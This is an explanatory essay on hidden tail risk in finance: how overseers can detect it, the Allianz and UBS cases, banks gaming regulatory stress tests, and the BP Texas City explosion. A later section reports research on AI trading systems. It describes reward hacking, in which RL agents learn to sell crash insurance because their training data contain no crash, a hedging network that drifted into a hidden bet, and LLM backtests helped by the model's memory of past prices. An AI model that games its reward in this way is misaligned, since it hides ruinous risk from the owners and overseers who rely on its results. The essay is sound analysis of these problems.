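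The study found no rise in tail risk, but this is weak evidence because the study appeared less than two years after the cap ended. A bank that adopted the 1%/99% strategy on the day the cap ended would still have had a 79% chance of avoiding a crash by then. More borrowing would also make any later crash more damaging for shareholders.

American research on clawbacks often studies accounting conduct, such as whether companies that voluntarily adopt clawbacks report their earnings more accurately. This is relevant to fraud and to bonuses based on false profits, but even a large improvement in reporting would be little evidence that clawbacks reduce hidden tail risk, which can exist even when the accounts are accurate.

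Researchers who want to measure tail risk directly face the same difficulty as the investor with a five-year record. Suppose a pay rule halves a bank's chance of a ruinous loss from 2% a year to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300 years of data

for banks with the rule, and as many for banks without it. With twenty banks in each group, that would take about 115 years. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats failures as independent and banks tend to fail together. A single crisis that hits forty banks tells a researcher much less than forty separate failures would.

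Share prices react faster, so a researcher can use them to estimate the risk of a crash before one happens. But they reflect only what investors know, and UBS's investors did not know about the main danger.

The UK shortened deferral in October 2025, which will allow another comparison because the change affected senior managers more than most other risk takers. Pay data could show fairly soon whether banks use the change to pay senior managers less. The effect on hidden risk will take much longer to see, because most managers who started using the 1%/99% strategy when the rule changed would still have clean records at the end of 2029.

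## What can an overseer check besides past returns?

A manager who uses the 1%/99% strategy holds a position that could ruin the fund from the first day. An overseer who examines the fund's positions can find that risk before it appears in the returns. The overseer can then estimate how much the fund would lose in a crash, charge the manager in advance for that loss, or limit the size of positions.

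### Revaluing a portfolio that has never lost money

An overseer can estimate what a crash would do to a fund by running a stress test on its current positions. Suppose a fund has $10 million in cash, and a share index stands at 5,000. Each month the fund sells puts on 10,000 units of the index, with a strike of 4,500 and one month to run. At $10 each, the puts bring in $100,000, or 1% of the fund's assets. The index has not fallen by more than 10% in any month since the fund opened, so the fund has never lost money.

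| Fall in the index by expiry | Fund owes | Result for the month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | +1% |
| 10% | $0 | +1% |
| 20% | $5 million | −49% |
| 30% | $10 million | −99% |

A sudden crash would hurt the fund sooner, because the puts would still have time left before they expired. If the index fell by 10% today and traders began pricing options at an annual volatility of 45%, the fund would have to pay about $2.3 million to buy its puts back.

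This test requires a complete list of positions and a way to price them. The overseer doesn't need to know how likely the crash is, and so doesn't need Lo's 475 years of data. But the test can't show whether the premium is fair compensation for the risk.

Reported prices can also be unreliable, because managers often set the values of assets that seldom trade. Lo noted that a manager can understate a good month's return and add the difference to a bad month's, which makes each month's return resemble the one before. He found this pattern to be statistically significant in eight of twelve hedge funds and in none of ten mutual funds. Assets that are hard to sell can produce the pattern without any manipulation, but an overseer who sees it should be wary of the values used in the stress test.

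### Moving the risk outside the scenario

If the manager knows that the overseer always tests a 20% fall, he can pass the test while making the fund more dangerous. He sells puts with a strike of 4,000 instead. These fetch only $2 each, so he has to sell 50,000 of them to collect the same $100,000, which his broker may not allow. If he does, the stress test shows a 1% gain, but in a 30% fall the fund would owe $25 million, two and a half times what it has.

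The overseer can instead ask how far the index would have to fall for the fund to lose half its money. The required fall is 20.2% with the original puts and 22.0% with the new ones, so changing the strike hardly helps the manager. But he could still sell hurricane insurance, which no test based on share prices would detect.

Structured Alpha, the Allianz funds that collapsed in March 2020, had promised investors crash protection from puts with strikes 10% to 25% below the market. The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment of the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, that he thought this protection had become too expensive by late 2015. He told a colleague to buy cheaper puts, and enough of them to pass the risk department's stress test. From February 2018, their strikes averaged 30% to 50% below the market. A put with a strike 40% below the market pays nothing at expiry if shares fall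 by 35%.

Some investors also asked for stress-test results. An Allianz affiliate calculated them, and its employees' pay did not depend on the funds' performance. But the reports reached investors through the fund managers, who altered more than 75 of them, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in the case against Allianz's US unit. Several colleagues knew about the changes but believed the managers were correcting errors, because the firm's data often contained errors. Investors who received the reports directly from the affiliate would have seen the original figures.

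Tournant earned more than $60 million from the firm over the period. The SEC (2025) reported that he was sentenced to 18 months of home incarceration and three years of probation, and had to forfeit $17.6 million and pay a $250,000 fine.

### How banks respond to regulators' tests

Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have regularly tested large banks against an imagined recession. The US Federal Reserve projects losses with the same model for every bank, while European banks use their own models and so can also improve their results by adjusting those models.

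Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the European bank stress tests of 2014 and 2016. They estimated how much of the change in each bank's projected loan losses came from the new scenario and how much from changes to the bank's model. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks that the new scenario should have hurt most. Better modelling alone is unlikely to produce this pattern, because there is no obvious reason it would help those banks in particular.

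Niepmann and Stebunovs built on a more favorable study by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, who examined the 2011 and 2014 tests and concluded that they were informative and unbiased. Banks may have needed a few rounds to learn how to influence the results, or the later comparison may have been better at detecting that influence.

Banks also change what they own. *Gaming the Test* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) compared banks in the 2021 and 2023 European tests with similar banks that were exempt. Before the tests, the tested banks cut their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily, by about 5%. The quarter of banks that later did worst raised their capital ratios by two percentage points beforehand, while the best quarter made no significant change. The improvement faded while the tests were still under way. The tested banks were typically about 18 times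 as large as the comparison banks, so size may explain part of the difference.

US banks have adapted to the stress test scenario itself. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that tested banks cut back on loans that lose the most under the test. An earlier version of their study, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, reported that the similarity of tested banks' portfolios rose by more than 5% between 2011 and 2016, but hardly changed at large banks that didn't take the test. Banks with poor results made their portfolios more like those of banks with good results. A crisis unlike the Federal Reserve's scenario could therefore hit many tested banks at once.

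Barbieri and colleagues found the opposite in Europe, where tested banks' portfolios became about 2% less similar. The models used in the tests may explain the difference, because if every bank is tested with the same model, the same portfolio will look good for all of them.

An inspection that banks know about in advance can also mislead an overseer. Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *Stressed Banks*, studied the European Central Bank's review of banks' asset quality. Banks sold risky securities after the central bank announced the review and bought risky securities again once it was over. In the meantime, other kinds of investors took on the risk.

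Unpredictable tests might help, but the Federal Reserve's stress tests have at times been easy to predict. The International Business Times reported that researchers at Columbia University and the US Treasury found projected losses in two years of tests to be "nearly perfectly correlated". The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that worries about banks gaming the tests are "misplaced or significantly overstated" and that the Federal Reserve should open its scenarios and models to public comment. Outsiders might well find mistakes in the models, but banks also have a strong incentive to use whatever they learn, because since 2020 the results have determined a large part of how much capital each bank must hold.

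Some studies, including *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021), offer some evidence that supervision during the tests makes banks more careful. None of these studies measures how many ruinous losses the tests have prevented, and there have been too few such losses to estimate this by counting them.

### Charging for the loss before it happens

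Lo noted that companies selling catastrophe insurance know the size and probability of the losses they cover, and set their reserves accordingly. An overseer could similarly deduct the expected loss from a trader's profit before calculating the bonus.

In the 1%/99% example, the expected payout is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a month, which equals the premium. The whole premium therefore goes into the reserve, and the manager reports no profit and earns no bonus. The money has to stay in the reserve even when the month ends without a loss, because otherwise the manager would receive the same bonus a month later.

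This corrects the bonus but may not cover the loss. The reserve grows by $1 million a month, and there is a 63% chance that the loss will come before the reserve reaches $100 million. Insurers need capital as well as reserves for this reason.

The charge has an advantage over a clawback because nobody has to recover money or prove fault. But the overseer has to estimate the probability of the loss, which a stress test doesn't require, and the manager gains if the estimate is too low. If a model puts the monthly risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the monthly charge drops from $1 million to $100,000, and the other $900,000 counts as profit. A manager whose bonus is 20% of profit would then earn about $2.2 million more a year. Even 33 years of results might not be enough to correct the estimate. The choice of model can also change measured risk a lot. When JPMorgan adopted a new value-at-risk model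 for its investment office, the office's measured risk halved overnight.

An overseer can avoid estimating the probability by charging the market price of the insurance. If other traders would want $1 million to take over the fund's obligation, the charge is $1 million, whatever the manager's model implies. This would remove the fake alpha from any option with a reliable market price, but it would also remove the reward for a manager who correctly spots that the insurance is overpriced. Many risks also have no reliable market price.

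The overseer could also base the charge on the stress test. The put-selling fund with $10 million earns $1.2 million a year in premiums. If the overseer charges 10% a year on the loss in a 20% fall, the deduction is $490,000, and for a 30% fall it is $990,000. The overseer still has to assume a probability, because 10% is the fair charge for a loss that comes about once in ten years.

US capital rules have a similar effect, because banks with larger stress-test losses must hold more capital, which is expensive. But this affects bonuses only if the bank passes the cost on to the desk responsible. Before 2008, UBS lent to all its desks on the same terms.

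### Limits that don't depend on a forecast

An overseer who trusts neither the scenario nor the probability can limit the positions themselves. Suppose the put-selling fund must buy a put with a strike of 4,300 for every one it sells at 4,500. If the new puts cost $5 each, the fund's monthly income drops from $100,000 to $50,000. But it can now lose at most

10,000 × (4,500 − 4,300) − $50,000 = $1.95 million

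or 19.5% of its assets, however far the index falls.

A limit on borrowing can catch risks that a ban on options would miss. Lo's second fund, which mimicked selling put options by trading ordinary shares, had to borrow heavily when prices dropped. In one week, its borrowing to hold one company's shares rose from about $249,000 to $1.24 million. A limit of $500,000 per company would have blocked most of that purchase. The overseer would have to check every trade against the limit, because a manager who gambles on one day a year can easily pass a monthly check.

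Limits on concentration work best if they also cover assets that everyone considers safe. UBS held $50 billion of super senior slices, and its risk model treated them as neutral. A cap of $5 billion on the total, before subtracting hedges, would have prevented most of the loss on them without anyone having to foresee a fall in US house prices. The overseer can enforce such a cap only by adding up holdings across every desk and account, since a manager can split a large position into several small ones.

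An overseer also has to check that managers obey the limits. The SEC found that Structured Alpha's managers had told investors that certain funds would accept no more than $9 billion, then exceeded that limit by over $3 billion. They had also agreed to take less risk with their largest client's money when markets were calm. According to the indictment, they exceeded the agreed return targets by as much as 200% in some cases. The firm's lawyers knew about the agreement, but the Department of Justice found that nobody in risk management or compliance was checking whether the managers followed it. When an internal audit in 2017 found errors in the marketing material, the firm asked the funds' own product specialists to review it, although their pay depended on the funds' results.

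### What the checks cost

Disclosing trades can destroy a good strategy's value because others may be able to copy them. Lo suggested that managers give clients a few measures of risk instead of their positions. An independent firm could see the positions in confidence, run the client's scenarios and send the results directly to the client. That would be enough for a fund that sells puts and holds them. For a fund like Lo's second one, the firm would also need to know what the manager plans to buy after prices fall, which may be the manager's most valuable secret.

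Limits on losses are expensive too. Lo calculated that a fund with an annual volatility of 75% would have to pay 15.4% of its assets to insure against losing more than 20% in a year. A limit on borrowing that stops a disguised put seller from buying after prices fall will also stop an honest investor who thinks the shares have become cheap, often when the market most needs buyers.

Such checks can also hurt companies that need loans. Abbassi and colleagues found that banks lent less after the European Central Bank announced its review and that firms found it harder to get credit. Bräuning and Fillat found that US banks mainly cut the supply of loans with large losses under the stress test, and some of the loans they didn't make would presumably have been worth making.

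Someone also has to sell crash insurance, and a pension fund that won't need most of its money for decades may be well placed to do it. A complete ban would exclude that fund along with the mimics, and investors who wanted protection would have to pay more for it or go without.

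## Would an AI trading system take hidden tail risk, and would current tests show it?

The managers described so far sell crash insurance because it brings them fees, bonuses or a reputation. A computer program doesn't have these incentives, but it can still end up with the same strategy because its developers train it or choose it by its results, often over a short period.

Researchers have tested two types of AI trading system. One learns to trade by trial and error, and much of the research on it is about how to hedge options. The other uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to read prices and news and decide what to buy.

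### How a program learns to sell insurance

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which for a trading system is usually a measure of profit. In each round of training, called an episode, the system makes a series of trades in a simulated or replayed market. The training software then adjusts the system so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely, regardless of why the reward was high.

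Suppose that in each episode the system can hold cash, which earns nothing, or sell crash insurance for $1. A crash occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes and costs the seller $2,000, so selling loses $1 per episode on average. The chance that 500 training episodes contain no crash is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case selling earns $1 every time, and the system learns to sell. If exactly one episode contains a crash, selling appears to lose $3 per episode, and the system learns to hold cash. No set of 500 episodes can show the true average loss of $1.

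Lo's 475-year calculation applies to developers too. Replaying the same history doesn't help, because it contains the same crashes each time. A developer can add crashes to a simulated market, but has to guess how often they happen and how bad they are.

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system scores well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not want. Selling insurance when the data contain no crashes is an example, because the designers wanted long-run profit but could only measure profit in the data they had. The simulator can make this worse if it ends an episode when the account is empty. With a $10 million account, a loss of $25 million then counts the same as a loss of $10 million, so the system has limited liability, like Armstrong's traders.

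This can happen without anyone deciding to hide the risk, so an investigator might find no altered reports or incriminating emails after a crash.

### A hedge that turned into a bet

A bank that has sold an option usually offsets the risk by delta hedging. Since 2019, researchers have also trained neural networks to decide how many shares to hold, an approach called deep hedging.

A trained network may do more than hedge. *Deep Hedging* (2021) shows that, under one common objective and with no trading costs, the learned strategy is the sum of a true hedge and a second strategy, unrelated to the option, that trades for profit.

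*Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also happens in a more realistic simulated market, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The system had sold a three-month call option on a $100 share, with a strike of $100, for $3.16. It could trade the share once a day and borrow up to $100. François and colleagues trained it on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on another 100,000.

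The researchers trained several versions to minimise expected shortfall (CVaR) at levels from 95% down to 1%. At 95%, this measure averages only the worst 5% of cases. At 1%, it averages all but the best 1%, so it is almost the same as the overall average.

François and colleagues then subtracted the delta hedge from each learned strategy, to see what the network had added.

| Cases the objective counted | Average profit of the added part | Rank correlation of the learned hedge with delta hedging |
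|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | $1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −$0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −$0.37 | 0.97 |

When the objective counted half of the cases or more, the system largely stopped hedging. The added part earned a high average profit but carried a risk of extreme losses, which François and colleagues called "a very fat left tail". When the objective counted only the worst 15% or less, the system stayed close to delta hedging and improved on it slightly.

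The system had probably turned a hedging task into the equivalent of selling a put. Simulated share prices rose by about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year, and the borrowing limit let the system hold about 1.03 shares. A system that mainly maximised average profit would have held that many all the time. Someone who has sold this call and owns one share keeps the $3.16 premium if the price rises, because the gain on the share covers the cost of the option. If the price falls to $80, the option costs nothing but the share loses $20, leaving a loss of about $17. Selling a put with a strike of $100 has the same pattern of payoffs. The published averages fit this explanation, since they imply that the system made about $3.30, close to the premium, in the better half of cases.

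Selling a put with a strike at today's price loses money fairly often, so this risk would not stay hidden for long. But the system had plenty of data, so its objective must have led it to make the bet. A trained system can therefore take tail risk because its data contain no crash, or because its objective gives the crash too little weight.

Counting only the worst 5% of cases corrected the objective in this market, where the system could trade only the share. This might not be enough for a system that can sell far out-of-the-money puts, because expected shortfall at the 5% level can miss a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

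*Deep Hedging* instead proposes training the system in an adjusted market where no asset offers an expected profit. The profit-seeking part then disappears. François and colleagues doubted that this would always work. When their objective counted the worst half of cases, the profit-seeking part narrowly failed the formal definition of a statistical arbitrage, which requires the risk measure to rate a strategy as better than doing nothing. But it behaved almost the same as the parts that met the definition, so a method that removes only formal arbitrages might leave it in place.

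Hedging systems do not always speculate, though. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) ran a similar test on a system that hedged with a call option and found no speculative part.

### Training on real crises

Simulated markets leave out much of what happens in a real crisis. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on actual S&P 500 prices and option quotes from 1996 to 2017. The system acted for a market maker, a firm that takes the other side of its clients' option trades and must manage the resulting risk. Each day it chose how much of the standard delta hedge to hold, from −20% to 200%. It was trained to improve the average result in the worst 5% of outcomes.

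From January 2018 to August 2023, the system's average loss in the worst 5% of 40-day periods was 3.1% smaller than with delta hedging. In volatile, falling markets it was 8.9% smaller, but in rising markets it was 7% to 10% larger. The system tended to leave the firm in a position that would gain if shares fell, and gave up a little average profit for this protection against a crash.

Someone who tested it over a short window, only in a rising market, would have seen larger tail losses than with delta hedging and might well have rejected it. The hedged managers in Di Maggio's model face the same problem.

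The 3.1% improvement is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested the system on periods that began on 1,386 different dates, but these overlap so heavily that the data contain only about 35 separate 40-day periods, and 5% of 35 is fewer than two. When they allowed for the overlap by resampling the calendar in 63-day blocks, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The training data were similarly limited. The system trained for 60,000 episodes on a history with fewer than 140 separate 40-day periods.

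They also trained the same system in other markets and tested each version on the same historical period.

| Training market | Change in tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Real prices and option quotes | 3.3% smaller |
| Real prices, options valued by a formula | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulated, with changing volatility | 1.1% smaller |
| Simulated, with constant volatility | 1.0% larger |

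(The first row averages three training runs, and the 3.1% figure averages five.)

The system trained in the constant-volatility market saw no crashes, but it stayed close to delta hedging and did not learn to sell insurance. Its objective depended only on bad outcomes, and the simulated share prices had no upward trend to exploit. Crash-free data are therefore most dangerous when the system can also gain from taking the risk.

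Rare contracts remain difficult to hedge even with real data. In *A Risk Sensitive Contract-unified Reinforcement Learning Approach for Option Hedging*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a system on S&P 500 options from 2008 to 2017 to balance average profit against expected shortfall. It had less tail risk than delta hedging in most tests. The exceptions were short-term options with strikes far from the current price, and Peng and colleagues thought they might have had too little data on these. Sellers of hidden tail risk often use such options.

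### Estimating losses beyond the data

A system that learns from its worst outcomes uses only a small part of its experience. François and colleagues adjusted their network after every 1,000 simulated paths, so each adjustment used 50 paths when the objective was based on the worst 5%, and would have used only one if it had been based on the worst 0.1%.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates very large losses from moderately large ones. A researcher picks a threshold *u*, records how far losses exceed it, and fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a higher ξ means that extreme losses are more common. If ξ isn't zero, the estimated expected shortfall at confidence level α is

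CVaR ≈ *u* + [σ ÷ (1 − ξ)] × [1 + (*s*^ξ − 1) ÷ ξ]

where *s* is the probability of a loss above *u*, divided by 1 − α.

Suppose 10% of episodes lose more than $5 million, σ is $1 million and ξ is 0.2. For the worst 0.1% of cases, *s* is 0.1 ÷ 0.001 = 100 and the formula gives an average loss of $15.7 million. With 1,000 episodes, this estimate uses 100 losses instead of one. But it is sensitive to the shape of the curve, and rises to $20.6 million if ξ is 0.3.

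Davar and colleagues built this method into reinforcement learning in 2025, but their technique needed a separate calculation for every adjustable number in the system, and the network François and colleagues used has about 9,900 of them. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) found a way to handle them all at once, which makes the method practical for neural networks. They tested their system on a hedging problem with rare extreme market moves. Under normal conditions it behaved much like a system trained on ordinary expected shortfall, and in extreme scenarios it lost less. This held for every size of training set they tried.

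The method works only if moderate losses contain information about extreme ones. That is plausible for a fund that revalues its sold puts every day, because the puts become more expensive whenever the market falls. But the 1%/99% strategy has no moderate losses, so the method has nothing to fit a curve to.

### What longer tests did to language-model results

A language model can trade without any of this training. A developer gives it recent prices and news, asks it for orders, and sends them to a broker or a simulator. Developers often extend this setup. FinMem keeps a memory of past events, FinAgent can use tools and read charts, and TradingAgents divides the work among agents with roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager.

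The evidence for AI trading systems mostly comes from short backtests, which run a strategy on past data to see what it would have earned. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Ten used real market prices and gave full dates for their tests, and in eight of these the longest continuous test lasted less than a year. Xu and colleagues counted only four studies that reported separate results for different market conditions, although a table in their review shows six.

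TradingAgents had Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on three large technology shares from January to March 2024. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, noted that all three shares were rising, so following the trend could have produced these ratios without any skill. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is also about 2 over a record as short as three months, compared with 0.35 over eight years. Even a precisely measured ratio this high would not rule out hidden tail risk, because Anson's simulated option seller had a ratio of 7.14 before its loss. Xu and colleagues cited a reproduction of TradingAgents on five shares over one year that had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after.

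Small changes to a test can reverse its result. FinMem's developers reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares over about six months. Nguyen and Pham pointed out that FinMem lost 22% in a re-test that ran about eight months and included trading costs. They scored eight systems on five basic standards, such as deducting costs and covering more than one type of market, and none met more than two.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the re-test in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*. They extended the tests of FinMem and FinAgent to 2004 to 2024 and added many more shares, including those of companies that had since left the stock market. The table shows the results for shares they picked at random from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test period.

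| | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.32 | 35% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 28% |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 24% |

Neither FinAgent nor FinMem had a statistically significant alpha in the tests where Li and colleagues measured it. They concluded that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.28 for buying and holding, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. The period seems to include only one such year, 2008, so this result probably reflects a single crisis.

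The agents' poor results are not a sign of hidden tail risk. A put seller's results look excellent until a crash, but these agents' results were mediocre over the whole period, and their largest falls were smaller on average than those from simply holding the shares.

### Market exposure and memory

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured where the agents' returns came from. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on 56 large US shares in the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. In the median run, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as favouring growth companies. Luck also made the models hard to rank. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random numbers ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average,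 while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the Chinese market in *From Knowing to Doing*. They ran ten models for 548 trading days, from January 2024 to April 2026. The models' returns came largely from market and style exposure. Stock selection added almost nothing for one model and lost money for the other nine.

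A language model learns from text published up to its training cutoff, which may include the outcomes it is meant to predict in a backtest. Both benchmarks also examined this problem. Wang gave one model no data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the cutoff, its guesses were not reliably better than chance.

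If a model remembers past crashes, testing it on a period that contains one is a weaker solution to the problem of short windows. A model that remembers March 2020 could sell insurance in every month except that one, so its backtest would include the crash without showing the risk. Testing only on data from after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem but shortens the window. One of Wang's models had a cutoff in June 2026, and the test ended that November, leaving about five months.

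Hiding names and dates is a compromise that allows a long test with less help from memory. Zhu and colleagues replaced both with codes. When a model could see a company's name, it called the share a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more. Given the same numbers without the name, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. Other models that tried to work out the company and approximate date from the coded data got both right at most 1.5% of the time. But these tests covered 2024 to 2026, and a famous crash might be easier to recognise from prices alone.

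News data can also let future information into a test. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when he matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when he used the time of publication. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so matching by date let the rule trade on news before it was published.

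### An agent that searches for strategies

Some systems use a language model to invent trading strategies and test them, which repeats Lo's problem of choosing the best of many funds. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every strategy the model tries and raises the passing score accordingly. The method, the deflated Sharpe ratio, starts from the best ratio that luck alone should produce:

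threshold = √*V* × [(1 − *g*) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

Here *N* is the number of strategies tried, *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, *g* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An agent can test 100 unrelated strategies on one year of data before its owner sees any results. Even if every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the best of them should have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 in the test.

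Gencay applied this and other checks to strategies from two language models, using US shares and exchange-traded funds. The checks rejected every strategy, including those from searches through as many as 100 candidates, but approved simple benchmarks that bought and held the market. He warned that confirming a moderate advantage takes decades of data or a large number of separate bets. For a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, a test with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level needs

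(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 31 years

The correction accounts for luck, but not for every kind of false record. Gencay planted a strategy that secretly used future prices, and it passed all the statistical tests with a Sharpe ratio of 35. A record of selling crash insurance that contains no crash would also pass, because both ratios are too high for luck to explain. The deflated Sharpe ratio penalises a strategy whose returns are skewed towards large losses, but only if those losses are in the record.

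### Live trading

Live tests solve the memory problem because they use events that happen after the model is trained, but they are usually short. LiveTradeBench, which lets models trade as prices and news arrive, ran for 50 days. The 1%/99% strategy has about a 98% chance of avoiding a loss for that long. Wang also noted that nobody can rerun a live test, so a model released next year can't be tested on the same days.

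QuantAgents, a system of cooperating agents, traded shares in mainland China and Hong Kong from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. Nguyen and Pham list its reported gains as 98% to 112% and its Sharpe ratios as 1.76 to 2.02. Even if the test lasted nine months, the 1%/99% strategy would have a 91% chance of finishing it without a loss.

### Whether the agents take hidden tail risk

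There is good evidence that short windows make language-model agents look better than they are, but none of the tests described here directly measures whether these agents take hidden tail risk.

The main reason is the limits on what the agents could trade. Li, Wang and Zhu and their colleagues let them only buy shares and sell the ones they held, so they could not sell options, lend money or bet on falling prices. Gencay's system could also bet against shares, but its strategies did not include selling options. An agent that buys shares without borrowing loses about 20% when they fall by 20%, and anyone who looks at its holdings can see that risk. A test with these rules can't show whether an agent would sell puts if it could.

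A language model might avoid hidden tail risk because it can learn about crashes without going through one, from accounts of Long-Term Capital Management and 2008 in its training text. It may also follow instructions to limit risk. When Wang added one rule to a model's instructions, asking it to keep 30% in cash when markets were uncertain or hostile, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. But the agents in Li and colleagues' tests did badly in falling markets despite their knowledge of past crashes.

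Even if a language model has no tendency to sell insurance, its developer may select for that behavior. Xu and colleagues found that FinMem's developers had chosen its risk setting based on which one earned the most during the test. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of an agent over six months, and one of them happens to run the 1%/99% strategy. That version has a 94% chance of a clean record, and with a clean record its Sharpe ratio would be higher than any of the others could achieve. The developer would probably choose it, for the same reason that clients choose the wrong fund managers.

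## What changes when the agent is an AI that manages money or operations?

The trading agents in these tests could not have sold crash insurance, because the researchers let them trade little besides shares. An AI system that runs a factory, a warehouse or a company's computers can take the same kind of risk without an options market, simply by leaving something undone.

### Saving a little every month

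Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month checking that it can restore its data from backups. A manager who stops the checks saves that money every month. Suppose also that without the checks there is a 1% chance each month that the company loses its data and finds that the backup doesn't work, which costs it $2 million. The average loss is $20,000 a month, twice the saving, but there is an 88.6% chance that the first year's accounts will show only the $120,000 saved.

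Many other savings follow this pattern. A factory saves money by servicing its machines less often until one breaks, as does a shop that keeps little stock until a supplier fails to deliver. A company that installs security patches late avoids some interruptions but leaves itself open to attack.

These risks can be harder to find than a sold option, which is a contract and often has a market price. A missed inspection has no market price and won't appear on the company's balance sheet. The risk may also start small and grow as equipment wears out. Suppose the chance of a breakdown is 0.1% in the first month and rises by 0.1 percentage points every month. A factory that does no maintenance then has a 92% chance of getting through its first year without a breakdown. If it gets through the first two years, its chance of getting through the third is only 69%, so a one-year trial would test the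 machines when they were least likely to fail.

### The refinery with an improving safety record

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting in the 1990s by Amoco, the previous owner, and then by BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe". CBS News reported that BP had ordered a 25% budget cut soon after taking over. EHS Today's *CSB* reported that in 2004 BP executives challenged their refineries to cut another 25% for the following year.

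Meanwhile, BP's injury rates were falling. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which tend to hurt one person at a time. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions is a separate task, called process safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. Like a fund's volatility, an injury rate measures frequent small losses and reveals little about rare large ones.

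Similarly, the government's workplace safety regulator concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Chemical Safety Board said this had left less attention for rare catastrophes.

The Baker panel also found that BP tended to focus on the short term, and that high turnover among plant managers seemed to have weakened leadership on process safety. But the panel's charter did not allow it to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion, and the panel could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

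The danger at Texas City wasn't well hidden either. The refinery had two other fatal incidents in 2004. Dittrick (2007) reported in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* that BP's internal audits had identified many of the problems that led to the explosion. Executives in London had seen such audits, and the CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, called their response "too little and too late". Texas City is therefore better evidence that a reassuring number can distract people from a known danger than that nobody could have known about the danger.

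### AI agents in simulated businesses

Researchers now test language-model agents by having them run simulated businesses. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 18 models ¥100,000 and a year to make money from online shops. Revenue took at least nine days to arrive, so an agent that spent too much on stock could run out of cash while waiting. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, two of them on day 17.

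Among the fourteen models that never went bankrupt, the two highest earners had the smallest average cash reserves. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank in every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. An owner who looked only at final assets would have picked a model with a small cash reserve.

That might have been the right choice. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, and never went bankrupt. But each model's five runs took place in the same simulated year, with the same calendar of disasters and supply shocks, and a harsher year might have bankrupted Sol. Even five runs without a bankruptcy in unrelated years would be compatible with a bankruptcy risk as high as 45% a year.

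*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model $1 million and 500 days to run a simulated software company, and ranked the models by the best of three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came second with $11.3 million, but its other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, so its average was about $3.8 million. All three companies would still have been in business at the end of a 180-day test.

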